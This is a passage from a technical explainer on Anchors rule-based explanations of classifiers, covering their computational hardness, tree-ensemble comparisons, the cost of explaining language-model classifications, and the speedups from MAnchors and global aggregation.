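La Malfa and colleagues expected Anchors to do better, because the boxes are small compared with the range of replacements the language model can produce. They stress that Anchors isn't designed to be robust in this sense. The test is also strict, because an anchor can fail at any of the many points in a box that aren't the embedding of a word. The experiments used only 40 texts, with networks small enough to verify.

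The same method can repair an anchor by adding the fewest words needed to make it robust. It can also test for bias. If no robust explanation exists without a particular name, the prediction depends on that name. In one review, the prediction depended on the names of the actor Salma Hayek and the director Julie Taymor.

### What certainty costs on tree ensembles

In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, Takemura and Inoue (2024) compare Anchors with two methods that work directly from the trees' structure. Their own method, which they describe as heuristic, treats each path through a tree as a candidate rule and chooses among the paths with answer set programming, a form of logic programming for search problems. The other, PyXAI, uses a solver to find "sufficient" rules, which guarantee the prediction.

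They measured precision and coverage on real validation records, with 100 resampled records in each of five rounds. These are the averages for Adult:

| Model | Method | Conditions | Precision | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Anchors | 3.3 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 1.90 |
| Decision tree | Answer sets | 8.7 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Decision tree | PyXAI, sufficient | 5.3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
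| Random forest | Anchors | 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 5.43 |
| Random forest | Answer sets | 6.4 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Random forest | PyXAI, sufficient | 18.8 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| LightGBM | Anchors | 93.6 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 27.92 |
| LightGBM | Answer sets | 4.9 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.35 |

In this example, the sufficient rules for the single decision tree are perfectly precise, cover more people than the anchors and take about a thousandth of a second to compute. For the random forest, the sufficient rules need six times as many conditions as the anchors and cover a twelfth as many people. Sufficient rules had lower coverage than anchors on 11 of the 13 datasets where Takemura and Inoue could run all the methods on forests. They had turned off PyXAI's rule simplification, so its rules may be longer than necessary.

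The guaranteed rules for the forest have a measured precision of 0.99, not 1, so the logical formula that represents the forest may differ slightly from the model that made the predictions. The solver's proof applies to the formula, and it guarantees a rule for the model only if the two match.

The answer set method has perfect precision on a decision tree because the path determines the prediction. In a forest, one path determines the output of only one tree out of hundreds, and the method's average precision ranged from 0.71 to 0.92 on those 13 datasets. Anchors averaged at least 0.98 on each of them.

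For LightGBM, a library for boosted trees, the anchors on the Adult dataset have an oddly high average of 94 conditions, although the dataset has only 12 features. The conditions must therefore refer to a finer encoding of the data. Takemura and Inoue suggest that the precision requirement forced the rules to be so specific. Their own rules had higher coverage than the anchors on all 13 datasets with this model, but those rules don't have to meet a precision threshold.

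### Why short, precise rules are hard to find

Finding the best rule can be hard even when the model is available as a formula. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) considers classifiers with yes-or-no features. It proves that deciding whether any set of at most k features fixes the prediction with a given probability is complete for the class NP^PP. Roughly, the problem combines two hard tasks: choosing among an enormous number of feature sets, and counting inputs to check each one. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) states the result for probability thresholds of at least 0.5 and below 1, with every input equally likely.

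An algorithm can avoid the difficulty of counting if it only has to distinguish sets with a precision of at least τ from sets with a precision of at most τ − γ, for some fixed gap γ. A moderate number of random samples is then enough to check a set, much as an acceptance margin shortens the acceptance test, but choosing the set remains hard.

Wäldchen and colleagues also prove that, even with the gap, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for d features and any α above zero, unless P = NP. With 100 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 63. Listing all 100 features gives a set at most 100 times larger than the smallest, so a fast algorithm's worst-case guarantee can't be much better than that. This limit also applies to the beam search in Anchors, whatever its settings, because that search is fast.

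Bassan and colleagues note that the hardness result also applies to tree ensembles and neural networks. Counting is easy for a single decision tree, and *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the problem drops to the class NP in that case. A solver can then find the smallest set by binary search on its size, which takes about four calls for 15 features.

For a decision tree, the removal procedure quickly finds a rule with no unnecessary conditions if certainty is required, because a set of conditions that allows a counterexample still allows it after more conditions are removed. This argument fails for thresholds below 1, because removing a condition can raise precision. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when two bits are equal, the instance is (1, 1), and D independently sets each bit to 1 with probability 0.1. Fixing both bits gives precision 1, fixing either one gives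 0.1, and the empty rule gives 0.82. At τ = 0.8, the procedure keeps both conditions because removing either one lowers precision below the threshold, even though the empty rule meets it.

### What works under restrictions

*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) looks for rules from which no single condition can be removed, but doesn't check whether several could be removed together. It tests the method on binarized networks that distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, such as 0 and 8. On average, explanations fix 19 to 30 pixels when they must guarantee the prediction, and 9 to 13 when the required precision is lowered to 0.99. The shorter explanations take much longer to compute, averaging 28 to 345 seconds instead of about half a second, and 11 of the searches for the pair 0 and 8 ran out of time.

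These are probabilistic abductive explanations. "Abductive" means reasoning back from a prediction to facts that would ensure it, and "probabilistic" means allowing a small share of exceptions. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) develops methods for decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, whose simple structure makes precision easier to compute.

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, treat the classifier as a black box, as Anchors does. Their algorithm is efficient and has guarantees for the size and precision of the explanation. It relies on an implicit decision tree that approximates the classifier. The tree may be far too large to build, but explaining an instance requires only the path that the instance follows. In a full tree of depth 20, that path has only 20 tests, even though the tree has over a million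 leaves. Given the hardness results, the algorithm can't guarantee a nearly smallest set of features for every classifier and every instance.

Another approach changes the model instead of the search. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains networks to output a small sufficient set of features with each prediction. Its probabilistic definition of sufficiency allows any distribution over the features, including continuous ones, so it can match the kind of guarantee that Anchors gives. But the method requires training a new network, so it can't explain a model already in use.

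## Explaining a language model's classifications: the cost in model queries

Anchors needs thousands of queries to explain one classification. These take little time when the classifier is a few hundred small trees, but a language model has to compute with billions of parameters for every query. *MAnchors* uses the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an openly available language model from Meta, to label 2,100 comments from film reviews as positive or negative. Standard Anchors takes 513 seconds on average to explain one of these labels, compared with 0.18 seconds for boosted trees on the Adult data. Explaining all 2,100 labels one after another would take 299 hours.

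### Where the time goes

The time for one explanation is the time per query multiplied by the number of queries. The number of queries depends on the number of search rounds, the number of candidates in each round, and the number of samples each candidate needs.

Suppose the search keeps one rule per round and finds a four-word anchor for a 20-word review, close to the average of 4.34 words for Llama. KL-LUCB uses a tolerance of 0.1 and an exploration rate of 10. Assume also that two candidates tie for the highest precision in each round, and the others are far enough behind that 50 samples rule out each one.

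| Round | Candidates | Precision of the best two | Precision of the others | Queries for the best two | Queries for the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 3,000 | 900 | 3,900 |
| 2 | 19 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 2,000 | 850 | 2,850 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 17 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 400 | 750 | 1,150 |

If the acceptance test reuses the samples from the bandit step, it adds about 50 queries, for a total of about 9,950. If the Llama experiment used a similar number, its 513 seconds average about 0.05 seconds per query, including the time to generate the perturbed text.

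The first two rounds account for two thirds of the queries, because yes-or-no outcomes vary most when the precision is far from 1. A wider beam needs more queries. With a beam of ten, the four rounds could have up to 515 candidates, and the first 50 samples of each would alone take almost 26,000 queries.

For a model behind a paid API, the bill depends on the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If each prompt has 100 tokens, including the instructions, the 9,950 queries for one explanation use about a million input tokens. Explaining all 2,100 comments would use about 2.1 billion.

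### What the cost formula leaves out

*MAnchors* gives the average cost of standard Anchors as

O( k × n log n × log(n/τ) × T )

where k is the number of rounds, n is the number of features (here, words), τ is the precision threshold and T is the time per query. The O means that the formula describes how the cost grows and omits constant factors.

The formula doesn't include the candidates' precisions, but in the bound for KL-LUCB each candidate adds a term that grows as its precision approaches the best candidate's. In the first round of the budget, the tied pair took 3,000 of the 3,900 queries. If one word instead had a precision of 0.90 and the other 19 had 0.50, about 1,100 queries would be enough for the whole round. The formula gives the same value in both cases because the number of words, the threshold and the time per query are the same.

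The formula also omits the tolerance, ε. Halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise the number of queries needed for the tied pair from 3,000 to about 12,000. Because the tolerance limits how many queries close competitors can require, a formula without precisions is less misleading at ε = 0.1 than it would be with no tolerance.

Raising the threshold τ makes log(n/τ) slightly smaller, so the formula implies that a stricter threshold requires fewer model queries. In the acceptance test, however, a stricter threshold requires more. KL-LUCB's exploration rate contains the logarithm of the number of candidates divided by δ, so the τ in the formula may be a mistake for δ.

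The formula may also overstate the effect of length. Increasing the text from 20 words to 40 triples the number of queries per round under the formula. In the budget, the extra words add 20 weak candidates per round at 50 samples each, which raises the total by only 40 per cent, to about 13,950 queries. The increase would be larger if the extra words included more close competitors.

### Reusing rules from earlier reviews

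MAnchors, short for memorization-based Anchors, avoids the expensive early rounds by starting from a rule that it found for a similar input. For each new review, it works as follows:

1. Convert the review into an embedding and find the most similar earlier review in memory.
2. If the similarity is below 0.6, run standard Anchors. Store the review with an intermediate rule from the search, one with a precision of at least 0.8, and return the finished anchor.
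3. If the similarity is at least 0.6, take the stored rule and replace each of its words with the most similar word in the new review.
4. Add words to this rule one at a time, each time choosing the word that gives the highest precision, until the rule passes the acceptance test at 0.95.

The paper calls step 3 a horizontal transformation and step 4 a vertical one. In its example, the rule for "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" is {"best"}. In "He was really nice today and helped me a lot", the closest word to "best" is "nice", so the new search starts from {"nice"}. The distances between words come from a fine-tuned version of BERT. Two words in the stored rule can map to the same word in the new review, which makes the adapted rule shorter.

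The method handles photographs the same way, with superpixels in place of words. For example, if a stored rule consists of one cat's ears, the adapted rule contains the superpixels in the new photograph that look most like those ears.

The method stores the broad intermediate rule because it is more likely to suit other reviews than a finished anchor, whose later words may matter only in the original text. In the budget above, the two-word rule has a precision of 0.85, so it could serve as the stored rule. A later review that starts from an equally good pair of words would skip the first two rounds and save 68 per cent of the queries.

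Reuse doesn't weaken the precision guarantee, because the stored rule only determines where the search starts, and the acceptance test still samples perturbed copies of the new review. Reuse can reduce coverage, however, because step 4 can add words but not remove them. If the stored rule maps to an irrelevant word, that word stays in the explanation, and the search has to add other words to reach the required precision.

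The pseudocode may also lengthen rules unnecessarily. It adds a word before first running the acceptance test, so an adapted rule that is already an anchor still gets another word. Its last line returns the candidate with the most coverage, whether or not that candidate passed the test. The missing requirement is probably an oversight, since the same paper's description of standard Anchors includes it.

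### How much time it saves

*MAnchors* reports average running times for six main combinations of model and task, and for two further tests with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and AG News contains news articles sorted by topic. The last column below shows what the speedup would be if running time were exactly proportional to the number of samples.

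| Model and data | Anchors (seconds) | MAnchors (seconds) | Speedup | Fewer samples | Speedup implied by samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Adult | 8.51 | 4.02 | 2.11 | 54% | 2.2 |
| Neural network, Adult | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.87 | 51% | 2.0 |
| Boosted trees, Adult | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.76 | 46% | 1.9 |
| Random forest, reviews | 32.10 | 18.92 | 1.69 | 32% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, reviews | 513.06 | 58.70 | 8.74 | 87% | 7.7 |
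| YOLOv8, photographs | 61.34 | 31.91 | 1.92 | 47% | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SST-2 | 269.96 | 59.17 | 4.56 | 78% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, AG News | 259.31 | 88.96 | 2.91 | 66% | 2.9 |

The Llama speedup is the least certain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 422 to 604 seconds for Anchors and 37 to 80 seconds for MAnchors, so the true speedup could be well below or above 8.74. The paper also gives the model as Llama 2 (7B) in its introduction but as Llama 3 in its description of the experiment.

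The paper gives two reasons why the other models gain less. Sampling is a smaller share of their running time, and the memory starts empty, which matters more for small datasets. The last column of the table gives little support to the first reason, because each model's speedup roughly matches its reduction in samples. An empty memory could explain part of the result for photographs, where each category has only 200 images and the memory takes up to 100 inputs per category to become useful. It can't easily explain why the random forest saved 32 per cent of its samples and Llama saved 87 per cent, since both classified the same 2,100 comments. The forest's anchors may have fewer words, which would leave fewer rounds to skip.

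These are averages over a stream of inputs. Someone who wants a single explanation gains nothing, because the memory is empty and the search runs in full. Filling the memory in advance would help, but standard Anchors would have to generate the explanations stored in it. The memory adds only about 3 MB to the 277 MB that Anchors uses.

### What happens to the rules

For Llama, the average rule grows from 4.34 to 5.39 words and average coverage falls from 0.10 to 0.09, while precision stays nearly the same. If the sampler keeps each word half the time, an extra word halves a rule's coverage, a much larger drop than the one from 0.10 to 0.09.

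The averages can still be consistent, because the shortest rules contribute most of the average coverage. Suppose one rule has three words and a coverage of 0.125, and another has six words and a coverage of 0.016. Adding two words to the longer rule raises the average length from 4.5 to 5.5 but lowers the average coverage by only 8 per cent. The extra words for Llama probably went mostly to rules that were already long, which are also the hardest to read.

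The size of this loss depends partly on the settings. The two new ones, a similarity threshold of 0.6 and an intermediate precision of 0.8, were chosen by grid search to give the largest speedup while changing coverage by less than 10 per cent and length by less than 25 per cent. The Llama rules are 24 per cent longer, close to the limit for length. For Gemma on SST-2, coverage falls from 0.17 to 0.13, a 24 per cent loss that exceeds the 10 per cent limit. On AG News it falls only from 0.50 to 0.48.

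A user can raise the similarity threshold to get broader rules, because the stored rules then come from closer matches. But more reviews will have no match, and the memory will take longer to become useful. Raising the intermediate precision saves more rounds.

### An error probability of 0.6

*MAnchors* sets δ to 0.6 for all experiments and describes this as the default for Anchors, but the 2018 paper uses 0.05 and Seldon's explainer for tables uses 0.1. The definition of δ in *MAnchors* is also inconsistent. Its wording makes δ the probability that a rule meets the threshold, while its formula makes that probability 1 − δ, so the confidence is either 60 or 40 per cent. The publication page for *MAnchors* mentions no code that would show which confidence level the experiments used.

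If δ really was 0.6 in the acceptance test, a rule can pass after ten matches in a row instead of 59. A rule with a precision of 0.90 isn't an anchor, but it produces ten straight matches 35 per cent of the time.

The effect on the bandit step is smaller. The exploration rate falls by ln(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5, which would reduce the budget for the 20-word review from 9,950 queries to about 8,300. Standard Anchors and MAnchors ran with the same δ, so their comparison is fair, but an explanation with the 2018 settings may take longer than 513 seconds.

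### Finding the most important words in a whole dataset

One way to find which words matter most to a classifier overall is to test every word in every document as a one-word anchor and combine the results. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, report that the released Anchors software took almost two days to do this for 10,000 documents, or about 17 seconds per document. After they optimised the code, it still took more than an hour. They then made the calculation up to 30 times faster by accepting less reliable results for individual words.

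Simply counting how often each word is an anchor favours common words like "the", which become anchors by accident. Dividing by the number of occurrences favours rare words, because a word that occurs once and is an anchor gets the highest possible score. Mor and colleagues model the documents as a mixture of anchor words and other words. With their settings, a word's score before smoothing is

2 × (its share of all anchor occurrences) − (its share of all other occurrences)

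Suppose "the" and "great" each make up 3 per cent of the anchor occurrences in a class. If "the" makes up 5 per cent of the other occurrences and "great" only 0.5 per cent, "the" has a score of 0.01 and "great" has a score of 0.055.

They reduce the running time in several ways:

- **Skipping hopeless words.** The program keeps a provisional list of the top 20 words. It stops testing a word if the word couldn't enter the list even by being an anchor in every remaining occurrence. This saves 30 to 40 per cent of the running time.
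- **Fewer replacements.** A smaller version of BERT fills each gap from its 50 most likely words instead of 500. This consistently improves the quality of the list.
- **A higher δ.** Each test uses fewer samples. The list also gets better in most of the experiments, and Mor and colleagues conclude that the default of 0.1 is too strict for this purpose.
- **A lower threshold for likely anchors.** If a word has often been an anchor before, its precision threshold drops, possibly as low as 0.55. This reduces quality the most.

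The quality of a list is measured by how far the classifier's probability for the class falls when the listed words are removed from the documents. Combining all the methods is fastest but usually gives a somewhat worse list, which shares about 80 per cent of its words with the list from the full calculation.

A higher δ does little harm here because random errors on individual occurrences tend to cancel out over thousands of documents. Lowering the threshold for likely anchors may do more harm because it can reinforce early mistakes. A word that passes a few times by luck then has a lower threshold, so it passes more often.

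The listed words do affect the classifiers. In one test, Mor and colleagues added the sentence "It is just a small item" to toy reviews for which the word "small" should push the classifier towards the wrong class. Accuracy dropped by 60 per cent, but by only 8 per cent when they used "usual" instead of "small".

The method doesn't help someone who needs to explain one decision. It considers only single words, so a pair such as {"not", "bad"} can't appear in the list. It also skips many of the tests and no longer requires every anchor to have a precision of 0.95.

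### Batching, caching and sample caps

Batching, or sending many perturbed reviews to the model at once, lowers the time per query because a graphics processor can handle 50 short texts together much faster than one after another. The confidence bounds remain valid as long as the batch size doesn't depend on the results. But large batches waste queries on weak candidates. For the 20-word review, a first batch of 100 instead of 50 would add 3,300 queries to the budget, an increase of a third. The explanation might still be faster on a local machine, but it would cost a third more through an API that charges by the token.

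Caching stores the classifier's answers so that an identical text needs no second query. The guarantee still holds if the model always gives the same answer to the same text. If the model samples its answers at random, the stored answer would count as several independent ones, making the confidence bounds too narrow.

Caching saves more queries on short texts than on long ones. With the default sampler, fixing "not" and "bad" in "This movie is not bad" leaves only eight possible versions, so eight queries are enough to calculate the precision exactly. A 20-word review has over a million versions, so only about 1 per cent of the 9,950 queries in the budget would be repeats.

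Storing finished anchors is riskier. If software finds a similar earlier review and shows its anchor without drawing new samples, the precision guarantee doesn't apply to the new review. MAnchors avoids this problem by adapting the stored anchor and testing it again.

A sample cap limits the number of model queries used for close decisions, and its effect depends on which step it ends. If KL-LUCB reaches a cap and returns its current leader, that candidate may be worse than the best one by more than the tolerance. The final rule may then be longer or narrower, but the acceptance test still checks that it is precise enough.

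A cap on samples in the acceptance test is safe only if the test rejects rules that are still undecided at the cap. Rejecting them makes the search miss some anchors. With a precision threshold of τ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and a single check after 100 samples, a rule passes only if all 100 match, so one with a precision of 0.98 passes 13 per cent of the time. With 500 samples, a rule needs 486 matches, and one with the same precision passes about 92 per cent of the time. Accepting undecided rules would save queries, but would not guarantee that their precision reaches τ.
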